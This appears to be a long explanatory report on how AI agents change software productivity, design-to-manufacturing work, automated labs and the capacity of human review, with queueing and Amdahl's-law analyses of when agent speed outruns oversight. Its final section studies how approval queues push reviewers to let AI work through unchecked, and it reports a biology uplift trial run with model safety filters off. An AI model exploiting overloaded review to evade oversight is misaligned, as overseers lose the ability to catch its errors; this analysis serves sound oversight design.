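METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

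METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers would not join a study that made them do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some people off too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the trial missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most. The developers also had trouble reporting their hours, because they often did something else while an agent worked.

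Trials have therefore fallen behind the technology. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found just 14 studies of programmers' productivity, published between 2022 and 2025, before the current agents. Surveys are quicker, but they have the same problem as other self-assessments. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on the question's wording. METR's own employees, who know the results of the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

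### Counting finished changes

Studies based on company records don't rely on people's memory, but their results can still be skewed by who chooses to use AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using such agents in January 2026. Over nearly four months, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than predicted without the agents, based on colleagues who never adopted them, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. The engineers already had AI assistance in their code editors, so this gain is on top of any from that assistance. The study was not randomised, and the researchers work for a company that sells one of the tools.

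*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain that took longer to appear. The study followed a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Conditions for this were unusually good, with no limit on how much AI developers could use. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

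Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then kept rising with experience. The company got close to its target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But there was hardly any improvement in the company's older code, and the researchers think the results are closer to an upper limit than to an average for the industry.

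One merged pull request can be worth far more than another. Epoch AI, a research group, tried to account for this by having three AI models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the core contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work, by these estimates, on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

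### Where the queue forms

At the company that doubled its output, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People increasingly approved changes without comment, which could mean that the code was fine or that nobody had read it closely. Pull requests that the company attributed to AI took 22% longer to go from the first saved change to a decision. AI may not have caused the delay, since developers may use it for different kinds of work than they do without it.

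Agents had done little to increase review capacity, the number of changes people can check carefully in a given time. Data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, fit this pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests. The average pull request was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer. Those teams completed only 21% more tasks, so most of the rise in pull requests did not correspond to more finished tasks.

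*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that public open-source projects merged pull requests from every agent it examined faster, on average, than those from humans. Requests from four of the five agents also received more comments than humans' requests did, so the speed does not seem to come from reviewers commenting less. Agents' changes may often be smaller and simpler, and some get no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that let changes through unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For changes by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Maintainers seem to focus on riskier changes, which is sensible if they judge the risk correctly. The share of projects that merge all agents' work unreviewed has been falling.

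Automated review does some of the checking. Anthropic found that its own AI reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Because it would have missed the rest, it is useful alongside a human reviewer but would be a poor replacement for one.

Agents can also shift an engineer's own work from writing code to checking it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, based on 1,110 written responses from Google engineers. The engineers said they used the time they saved generating code to audit it.

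### Defects and failed releases

The evidence that overloaded reviewers let through more broken software is weaker than the evidence for the review queue. At Google, Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated C++ changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but programmers reverted them only about 0.9 times as often. Automated checks and reviewers apparently stopped many of the bad changes before release. The code that got through used 5% to 8% more computing resources because it copied data unnecessarily and used hand-written loops where the company had faster standard functions.

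He and colleagues also found that the rate of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. This suggests that each change was no more likely to be faulty, but twice the output still means about twice as many faulty changes. In established open-source projects, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no surge in rework within 90 days of a merge, though people reverted some agents' code much more often than others'. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no broad decline in code quality after open-source projects adopted AI, and no clear change in how often automated tests failed.

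Survey findings on software releases are less encouraging. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses from technology workers. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, summarised the result in *DORA 2025* as better throughput but often less stability, and told TechTarget that the gain was "not a huge improvement". One measure of stability is the change failure rate, the share of releases that fail. The software measurement company DX reported in the second quarter of 2026 that this rate had become more erratic, with many organisations moving by up to three percentage points against an industry benchmark of 4%. In DX's view, AI amplified this instability but did not create it.

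These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on the organisation. Google has extensive automated checks and people whose job is to review code, while many firms in a broad survey have less of both. DeBellis and colleagues similarly conclude that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Each of these measures misses some problems. A company can only revert a fault it has noticed, and a 90-day study will miss code that becomes hard to change after two years.

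### Software by people who cannot program

People who have never learned to program can now make working software by describing what they want, trying the result and asking for changes. Developers call this vibe coding, especially when the person accepts the code without reading it. For a bakery owner who wants an order page, the gain in speed is hard to express as a percentage, because without an agent the owner would have had to hire someone or do without.

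Much less is known about how well this works for people without formal training than for professional programmers. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, by about 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without that training can direct it through complex technical work. It called the data early signals and said it did not yet have a full answer. The company studies offer a small hint. In He and colleagues' study, managers had the largest proportional gain in output, and at Microsoft, senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers. Many of these managers probably know how to program, though, even if they rarely do it.

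Security is a particular problem because using the software doesn't show whether it is secure. The bakery owner can place a test order and confirm that it arrives, but that test won't reveal that anyone can read other customers' orders by changing a number in the web address. A professional would know to check for this, but the owner may not know that such a flaw exists. A Microsoft engineer raised the same concern about junior colleagues, who "don't know what they don't know".

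*Not All Agents Are Equal* searched professional projects for signs of mishandled credentials, such as passwords or access keys written into the code, and found them four times as often with the worst agent as with the best. Those projects usually have maintainers who can spot a password in a file. The bakery has nobody to do that, so the owner might miss such mistakes, and the bakery's safety depends more on which agent the owner happened to choose and on what the hosting company checks.

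*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a study by Asdaque and colleagues, who found that vibe coding by beginners who contribute to shared projects creates more review work for the maintainers.

Upkeep may be the larger burden. He and his colleagues cite an experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. They also cite research suggesting that AI weakens programmers' understanding of their own code. The experiment is reassuring for companies, which can assign another programmer to a broken page. The bakery owner can only describe the problem to an agent and test the repair the same way as the original. This will often be enough, but if the agent fails, a programmer will have to work out from the code alone what the page does and why.

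## Can a plain-language request produce a physical object or a laboratory result?

Suppose the bakery owner now wants a metal bracket to hold up a shelf of mixing bowls. A language model can write all the digital files needed, from the design to the machine instructions. People have already described simple parts to a model, printed the result and found that it fit. But a bad bracket is harder to correct than a bad web page, which the owner can replace in a minute. It wastes metal and machine time, and the bowls may fall on somebody.

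### From a request to a design file

"Make me a bracket for my shelf" leaves out nearly everything a workshop needs to know. A usable specification gives at least the load, the material, the size and the bolts. If the model asks, the owner might answer that the shelf and bowls weigh 40 kg and that two brackets will share the weight. The model then chooses an L-shaped aluminium bracket and writes a design file in CadQuery, a free tool for describing solid shapes in the programming language Python:

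```
import cadquery as cq
leg, width, thick = 80, 40, 6      # millimetres
hole = 6.5                         # lets a 6 mm bolt through

bracket = (cq.Workplane("XZ")
  .polyline([(0,0), (leg,0), (leg,thick),
             (thick,thick), (thick,leg), (0,leg)])
  .close().extrude(width)
  .faces("<Z").workplane(centerOption="CenterOfBoundBox")
  .pushPoints([(-20,0), (20,0)]).hole(hole))
```

The "polyline" command draws the outline of the L, and "extrude" stretches it into a solid 40 mm wide. The last two lines make two holes in the leg that supports the shelf, and the leg against the wall needs similar lines for its bolts. Engineers call a file like this parametric because they can change a named size and rebuild the part, which is the normal way to work in computer-aided design (CAD).

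Rebuilding the part can go wrong. The code keeps the two holes 40 mm apart whatever the leg length, so if the owner later shortens the legs to 40 mm, the program runs without an error but puts both holes on the edges of the part.

### Checking the strength

The simplest strength check treats the shelf leg as a beam fixed at the corner, with the whole load at its tip. The highest stress is *σ* = 6*FL*/(*wt*<sup>2</sup>), where *F* is the load, *L* the distance from the corner to the tip, *w* the width and *t* the thickness. Half of 40 kg weighs about 200 newtons, so the stress is 6 × 200 × 74 / (40 × 6<sup>2</sup>), or about 62 newtons per square millimetre. A common aluminium alloy bends permanently at around 275, so the bracket has a comfortable margin. If it were 3 mm thick, the stress would rise to about 257, leaving almost no margin.

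The formula leaves out the bolts, the wall and the sharp inside corner, where stress concentrates. Engineers account for these with finite element analysis, which uses software to divide the part into many small pieces and calculate the forces on each. *Fabrication Engineering*, a blog article, lists sharp inside corners and walls too thin for the manufacturing process among the faults of generated brackets. It also describes MechStyle, an MIT system for restyling 3D models. Only 26% of models that AI had restyled stayed strong enough, but when the system ran the analysis during restyling, all 30 test models did. Adding decorative brick and cactus textures is very different from designing a shelf bracket, so the 26% doesn't show how often a bracket would fail. The improvement is more relevant, because engineers can run the same kind of analysis on a bracket without using any metal.

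### From the design to the machine

A milling machine needs instructions for every movement of its cutter. *MillBill* (2026) describes the work between the design and those instructions. A programmer chooses the operations and their order, the cutters, the speeds and the sides from which to approach the metal, then generates the cutter's path and simulates it. The result is G-code, the step-by-step language of most cutting machines and 3D printers. These lines drill the first hole:

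```
G21 G90          ; use millimetres and fixed coordinates
M3 S3000         ; spin the drill at 3,000 turns a minute
G0 Z5            ; go to 5 mm above the metal, at full speed
G0 X20 Y20       ; move over the first hole, at full speed
G1 Z-8 F300      ; drill to 8 mm below the surface, slowly
G0 Z5            ; lift the drill out
```

A stray minus sign in the third line would leave the code valid but send the drill into the metal at full speed. A small machine that moves at 15 metres a minute covers the last 50 mm in a fifth of a second, so nobody watching could press the stop button in time. Machinists therefore simulate a new program and often run it slowly, or in the air above the part, before cutting.

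Even a correct program can cause a crash. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that safe movement depends on how the machine is set up at the time, including the position of the clamps and the size of the metal block. It argues for a separate checker with fixed rules to prove that the cutter will stay clear of everything else. That proof still depends on someone measuring the clamps correctly.

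The same kind of mistake becomes more expensive the later anyone finds it:

| Where someone finds the mistake | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Each bracket must hold 40 kg, not half of it | One more question |
| Design file | The holes are on the edge | Minutes to rebuild |
| Strength check | The leg is too thin | Minutes to recalculate |
| Simulated toolpath | The cutter passes through a clamp | Minutes to change the path |
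| Machine run | The real clamp is not where the simulation had it | A scrapped part, a broken cutter, a damaged machine or an injury |
| Use | The leg bends under the bowls | Broken bowls or an injured baker |

### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?*, Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of a language model across this whole process. They reasoned that designs, manufacturing instructions and performance measures can all be written as short programs, so each stage is a translation from one formal language to another. They tested the versions of GPT-4 available between May and July 2023 on creating designs, varying them, planning their manufacture, estimating their performance and searching for better ones. They also built a cabinet and a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) with its help.

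GPT-4 could draw on broad information about materials and manufacturing methods, reuse earlier designs, and often fix errors that users pointed out. It was poor at spatial reasoning and calculation, gave wrong justifications for its answers, and had trouble meeting several requirements at once. When it changed a design, it sometimes dropped earlier features or introduced new errors, so a user who asked it to thicken the bracket would have needed to check the holes again. Makatura and colleagues counted its unrequested suggestions as both a strength and a weakness.

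In *Evaluating Large Language Models for G-Code Debugging, Manipulation, and Comprehension*, Jignasu, Marshall and colleagues tested five models from late 2023 on code for 3D printers. In a 204-line file, they changed one "G1", an ordinary straight move, to "G13", which is not a valid command for such a printer. GPT-4 found the error at once, and Claude 2 found it after a hint. GPT-3.5 failed, and the two open models didn't recognise the file as G-code. The researchers also asked the models to move, enlarge, skew and rotate simple shapes by editing the code. The models did better on a single printed layer than on a whole object.

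Invalid commands are among the easiest errors to find, because a few lines of software can check each command against a list of valid ones. Valid commands in the wrong place are much harder to find, for people as well as software. The list of definitions that Jignasu and colleagues gave the models describes M109 as setting the bed temperature, but on most hobby printers M109 heats the nozzle and M190 heats the bed.

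Early models were no better at milling. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a test in which GPT-4 produced more correct toolpaths than GPT-3.5, but only for simple operations such as drilling, and with a lot of help from the user. *GLLM* (2025) describes a tool that turns plain requests into G-code for people with little experience of programming or machining software, who are also the least likely to notice an error such as a stray minus sign.

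### Programs that run factory equipment

Factories also run on programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read buttons and sensors and switch motors and valves many times a second. The program for a press that bends brackets might include this line:

```
Press := StartButton AND GuardClosed;
```

The press moves only if someone holds the button and the safety guard is shut. If a model left out "AND GuardClosed", the program would still compile and pass a quick test with the guard shut, but with the guard open the press could close on an operator's hand.

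LLM4PLC, a research system from 2024, had a language model write such programs and ran them through a compiler and a model checker. A model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that would break a stated rule. The language model then used the error reports to revise its code. With this help and extra training, the share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The model checker would catch the press error only if an engineer had written down the rule that the press must never move while the guard is open. Many factories already put such rules in separate safety circuits, so a mistake in the main program can't override them.

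### How good the designs are in 2026

Models are much better at geometry now, but their test results depend heavily on how difficult the shape is. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave models from late 2025 written descriptions of 600 parts and allowed up to three retries when the code failed. When given descriptions of a part's appearance, GPT-5.2 failed to produce a valid solid for 11% of basic shapes, 20% of shapes with standard features such as combined shapes and rounded edges, and 68% of shapes with advanced features such as a profile swept along a curve. The bracket belongs in one of the easier groups.

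A valid solid can still have the wrong shape. Text2CAD, a specialised model in the same test, failed to produce a solid for only 2% of the advanced descriptions, but its shapes scored 0.04 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones.

Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested the newer GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice. In 12 tasks that started from text, its designs met every listed requirement, and 11 were valid solids. Some designs still had gaps between pieces that should have joined, or drive parts with nothing to hold them, because the requirements hadn't mentioned these details.

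In one of their tests, Astra had to build a general-purpose bracket from an engineering drawing. After 28 minutes it produced a valid solid of nearly the right size, but left out some of the holes. The researchers repeated the test once with web search off and once with most of the dimensions missing from the drawing, and both times Astra included all the holes. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but a user could exploit such variation by making a part twice and comparing the results. In another drawing, Astra misread an upside-down 6 as a 9 and made the head of a part 9 mm thick. Comparing the head with the neighbouring shaft would have ruled out that reading.

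Editing was less reliable than drawing. Zou and colleagues had Astra rebuild 11 existing parts as parametric files, and only six were valid enough to test further. They made ten changes to each of the six, altering one dimension at a time, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. In one failure, deepening a housing filled in its holes.

Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, scored complete agents on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's coding tool, averaged 61% overall and 85% on parts from drawings. Tasks could earn partial credit, so 61% is not the share of parts that were right. The scoring is strict, and a part whose volume is off by 1% gets no credit for volume. Chen and colleagues, who work for a company that makes AI for CAD, say a high score does not certify that a part is ready to manufacture.

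Better tools can improve results, as better models do. In *CADMAGEDDON* (2026), a fairly small open model scored 0.933 out of 1 on 23 parts when it had tools for viewing a scanned shape and detecting its features. In a general-purpose agent without those tools, the same model's best score in two attempts was 0.790. Software companies are making it easier to connect models to design tools. PTC (2026), which sells the CAD program Onshape, now lets outside language models write and debug reusable design commands in it. After checking a bracket-making command once, an engineer can reuse it many times without a model.

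Assemblies remain difficult for language models. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* reports that Astra scored 0.59 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 on BenchCAD 2.0, a test of parts, assemblies and circuit boards. When a type of part in an assembly scored zero, its shape was usually right but its position was wrong. In one clamping mechanism, Astra put all 36 jaws 22 mm out of place. On a circuit board with 101 components, it connected two supply voltages to each other and to ground, which would ruin the board. An unreleased OpenAI model has since scored 0.875, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware*, so such figures go out of date within weeks.

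### Objects that people have made

Plain-language requests succeed most easily with small plastic parts that nobody depends on for safety. Asianet Newsable's *Man Loses Coffee Grinder Lid* reports that Austin Petersmith asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a lost lid for a 2012 coffee grinder. The agent found the part in an old catalogue, estimated its dimensions from photographs and compatible accessories, and delivered a printable file after about 20 minutes. The lid fitted on the first try. According to Главком's *ШІ навчився проєктувати деталі для 3D-друку за голосовим описом*, an engineer made a spoken request instead, in a four-minute video about a shower drain that collected hair, and showed the measurements with a digital calliper. Astra designed a part by operating the CAD program Fusion 360, and it also fitted. People post their successes more often than their failures, so we can't infer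 the success rate from these cases.

OpenAI ran a more ambitious experiment, in which two employees used Astra to design a voice-controlled device for working with Codex, including its case, circuit board and built-in software. They guided the model and checked its work but did not edit the files themselves. The design took less than a week, and an outside manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. Astra had not consistently allowed for the precision of the manufacturing processes or the details of assembly. The manufacturer's requirements exposed these errors, and the design needed several rounds of revision before the prototypes were delivered.

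The better machining systems leave the exact geometry to conventional software. *MillBill* warns that when a model writes its own toolpath code, one wrong number can produce a program that runs but cuts the wrong part. In its system, the model makes the machining decisions, and conventional software calculates the toolpath, simulates the cut and measures where the result differs from the design. *LLM-ADAM* (2026) takes a similar approach to checking G-code before a 3D printer runs it. It splits the work into several specialised steps linked by fixed software formats, because a single model would have to read a long program, find the settings, know their safe limits and compare the numbers all at once.

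### Robots that take spoken instructions

A robot has to handle objects that aren't exactly where it was programmed to find them. In SayCan, a Google project from 2022, a language model chose among skills that a mobile robot already had, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can, while other software estimated which of those skills would work from the robot's position. The system produced a suitable plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, so some suitable plans failed during execution.

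In late 2025, MIT researchers described a system that builds furniture from speech. A language model works out which object the speaker wants, and another AI model generates its shape. Conventional software then divides the shape into identical cubes and plans an order in which a robot arm can stack them. The system can build a simple piece in as little as five minutes. People can take the furniture apart and reuse the cubes, so a mistake wastes little material. Magnets hold the cubes together, which limits how much weight the furniture can bear.

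Some newer robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics from 2025, turn camera images and an instruction into movements without first writing a program. This suits changing surroundings, but a supervisor has no program to check beforehand, unlike a machinist, who can read the G-code. Safety then depends more on limiting the robot's force and speed and on fencing it off.

### Laboratories that run themselves

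An automated laboratory has robots that measure out liquids and move samples between instruments. If the robots are controlled by code, a language model can plan an experiment, write the code to run it and read the results. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, did this in 2023. It looked up known chemical reactions, read the documentation for the lab equipment and wrote code to run the reactions on that equipment.

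In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory, reported a much larger experiment. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, a common technique that uses expensive ingredients. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the rest, instruments measured how much protein each mixture made, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method.

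The speed came from running about 6,000 mixtures per round, not from faster reactions. A scientist who approved a round would therefore approve about 6,000 experiments at once, which is reasonable when the ingredients are harmless and a failed mixture costs pennies. The task also suited a machine unusually well because it involved one protein and a result that an instrument could read as a number. People still had to prepare the ingredients, load the equipment and improve the procedures.

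### Novices at the laboratory bench

The results look very different when people have to do the physical work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with nobody to teach them the techniques.

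The researchers wanted to know whether AI gives novices dangerous skills, so the tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

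AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and ingredients. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but the requests were no more likely to be right.

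Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how to handle a flask without contaminating it, which is hard to learn from a written answer. By the end, the group with AI thought it was less useful than they had at the start, while the group without it had become more confident that it would have helped.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's. Better answers should help people choose the right DNA, but should help less with poor manual technique. The GPT-5 experiment avoided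 that problem by using robots, which most novices do not have.

### A time budget for the bracket

For the bracket, most of the time that could be saved is in the digital work. The times below are invented but plausible for a small workshop making one bracket. The 40 minutes for the design file is close to Astra's average of 42 minutes for simple designs from text.

| Step | Without a model | With a model |
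|---|---|---|
| Agree on the specification | 30 min | 10 min |
| Make the design file | 60 min | 40 min |
| Check the strength | 30 min | 5 min |
| Prepare and simulate the toolpath | 60 min | 15 min |
| Fetch the metal and set up the machine | 45 min | 45 min |
| Cut the bracket | 40 min | 40 min |
| Clean, measure and test it | 35 min | 35 min |
| **Total** | **300 min** | **190 min** |

The digital work takes 70 minutes instead of three hours, but the whole job becomes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the model did its part instantly, the physical steps would still take two hours, so by the same arithmetic as for software, the job could be at most 2.5 times as fast. If a mistake by the model ruins the first bracket, repeating the physical steps brings the total to 310 minutes, longer than the job took without a model.

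For an order of 100 brackets, with a single setup and five minutes of inspection per bracket, the physical work takes about 76 hours. Saving 110 minutes of preparation shortens that job by only about 2%. A model could save more time by finding a faster way to cut the metal, though the cutter and the machine would still limit the speed.

Waiting can matter more than any of these steps. If the metal takes three days to arrive, the owner will hardly notice two hours saved on the design. If the only available designer is booked for two weeks, a model that can do the design instead removes that wait, even if it draws more slowly than the designer would have.

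The physical steps also give people time to find mistakes, but only some kinds. A machinist checks the finished bracket against the design file, so if the model got the load wrong and made the design too thin, the bracket will pass. An experienced machinist might still ask what it is for and refuse to hand it over. Someone who prints a plastic bracket at home overnight has several hours to stop the job, but probably won't know there is a reason to.

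## When does faster action outrun human review?

Human review fails when harm becomes permanent before anyone can step in, or when requests for approval arrive faster than people can check them. Nobody can react in time to stop a drill that plunges into metal in a fifth of a second. People do have time to step in when a hundred agents each work for an hour, but together the agents may produce more than anyone can read.

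### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) that people can criticise a machine in theory, but their criticism might come long after it mattered. He was answering the common view that a machine must stay under human control because people built it and can interfere with it at any time. A driver can always brake, but the car may hit a wall before the driver has seen it and reacted.

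Wiener gave the example of a program that learned to play checkers from its own past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that people might eventually understand everything such a machine does, but not necessarily in time to prevent harm. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, did not share this concern, and his comments on Wiener's papers mention Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

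Wiener also saw that a stop button is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his body no longer senses its position. In another example, a factory makes as many bottles as it can. The owner could stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

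Wiener wrote that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose. Through a language model, people give the machine that purpose in a sentence, which can have two reasonable readings, as the one about Maria Lopez's refund did.

### Enough time to stop

Wiener's argument amounts to a condition on time:

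*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

Faster action outruns human review when the harm becomes too difficult or expensive to undo before people can notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the machine.

Suppose the online shop's agent runs a script at 2 p.m. that wrongly refunds 400 customers, one per second. It finishes in under seven minutes, probably before anyone notices. If the money leaves at once, the shop has lost control of it. If the bank holds the payments until 6 p.m. and lets the shop cancel them before then, a clerk who checks the list at 5 p.m. still has an hour to stop them. The agent is equally fast in both cases, so its speed alone doesn't determine whether people can keep control.

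The condition applies mainly to a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, an action can't do harm before somebody has looked at it, but people may not be able to get through all the requests.

### Enough people to check

A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour, but a backlog can form even at 28 or 29 an hour because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Several may come at once, and the reviewer can't use the quiet minutes before they arrive to get ahead. The closer the reviewer is to full capacity, the longer each backlog takes to clear.

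Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*<sup>2</sup>)/2 × *τ*

Here *τ* is the average review time, and *ρ* is the number of requests per hour divided by the number the reviewer can handle per hour. The variable *c* measures how much review times vary, and equals their standard deviation divided by their average. The formula assumes a single queue, requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and a reviewer whose speed doesn't depend on queue length. It gives a long-run average and holds only when *ρ* is below 1.

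A common further assumption is that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. Then *c* is 1, the middle term disappears, and the waits for a two-minute review are as follows:

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 min |
| 24 | 80% | 8 min |
| 27 | 90% | 18 min |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 min |
| 60 | 200% | the queue never clears |

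Going from 24 to 28.5 requests an hour increases the work by 19% but makes the average wait almost five times as long. At 60 an hour, the queue grows by 30 requests every hour, so an eight-hour day ends with 240 left over, which would take another full day to review. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average wait at rates below capacity would be half as long. Waits would be longer if agents submitted requests in bursts.

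A second reviewer wouldn't be enough for 60 requests an hour, because the two would have no spare capacity to clear a backlog. A third would cut the average wait to just under a minute. Hiring can therefore solve the problem, but the shop needs enough reviewers to handle more than the average load.

Many requests can also time out even when the average review meets the deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, gives the example of a company that holds every purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. At 24 requests an hour, the average order waits eight minutes and takes two minutes to review, exactly 600 seconds in total. But about 37% of orders would take longer than that, so the system would refuse many sound ones. Besanson accepts these refusals because the opposite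 rule, letting an order through when time runs out, would switch off human approval just when the managers were busiest.

### Why checking takes over the job

The arithmetic that limited the shop's refund page to about 1.2 times its old speed is called Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued against building machines from many processors that work at the same time. About 40% of the instructions in a typical program did housekeeping that had to happen in sequence, so he argued that effort spent speeding up the rest was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much. His paper contains no equations, and the formula named after him came later.

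Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 80 to write something and 20 to review it, and an agent does the writing 20 times as fast. The writing now takes four minutes and the whole job takes 24, so the job is only about 4.2 times as fast. Review's share of the time rises from 20% to 83%. Someone who does these jobs one after another for eight hours used to spend about an hour and a half reviewing. With the agent, they finish 20 jobs and spend six hours and 40 minutes reviewing.

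*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) extends this to all the human effort in working with an agent, including stating the task and correcting errors. Liang simulated jobs in which 30% of the decisions needed a person's input. A much more capable agent cut the human effort per decision by more than half, but a job twice as long still took twice the effort. Liang admits that this proportionality is largely built into the assumptions. People spend less effort when software can check the result, as it can for a mathematical proof or code with good tests. But as long as some decisions need a person's input, a longer job still takes proportionally more effort, because somebody has to say what the result should be.

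In real software projects, the gains from agents also shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in which autonomous agents raised the number of saved changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Review probably explains some of the difference. Some of the extra changes may also have been fragments that didn't need separate releases.

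### The pressure to skip review

When the job took 100 minutes, skipping the 20-minute review would have made it 1.25 times as fast. With the agent, skipping the same review cuts the job from 24 minutes to four, making it six times as fast. The review is no more tedious than before, but it now takes up most of the job's time.

A long queue adds to the pressure. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate when a reviewer who wants to keep total costs low should bother to check a piece of AI work. Let *π* be the chance that it contains an error, *K* the loss if the error gets through, *κ* the rate at which checking removes the remaining risk, and *θ* the cost of keeping everyone else waiting for another minute. The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of *κπK*, so checking is worthwhile only if

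*π* > *θ*/(*κK*)

If an error costs $100, *κ* is 0.5 per minute and a minute's delay costs $1, the reviewer should check anything with more than a 2% chance of error. If the queue grows until a minute's delay costs $5, the threshold rises to 10%. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's own examples, risky work becomes more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets more doubtful work through unread.

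This reviewer is neither lazy nor tired and considers all the harm each error would cause, but real reviewers may give that harm less weight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes a rational choice even for people who mean to be careful.

At the company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21% as the load on each reviewer doubled. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically. Even so, the rate of reverted changes stayed flat.

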